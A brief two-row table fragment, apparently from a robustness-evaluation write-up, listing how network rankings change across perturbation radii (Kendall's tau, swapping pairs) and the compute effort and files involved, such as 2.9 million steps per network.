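| Ranking | Pairs that swap, or Kendall's $\tau$, across radii and measures | B swaps with A and C between radii 2 and 4 |
| Effort and files | Steps spent on each network, code, seeds, perturbed images | 2.9 million steps per network |
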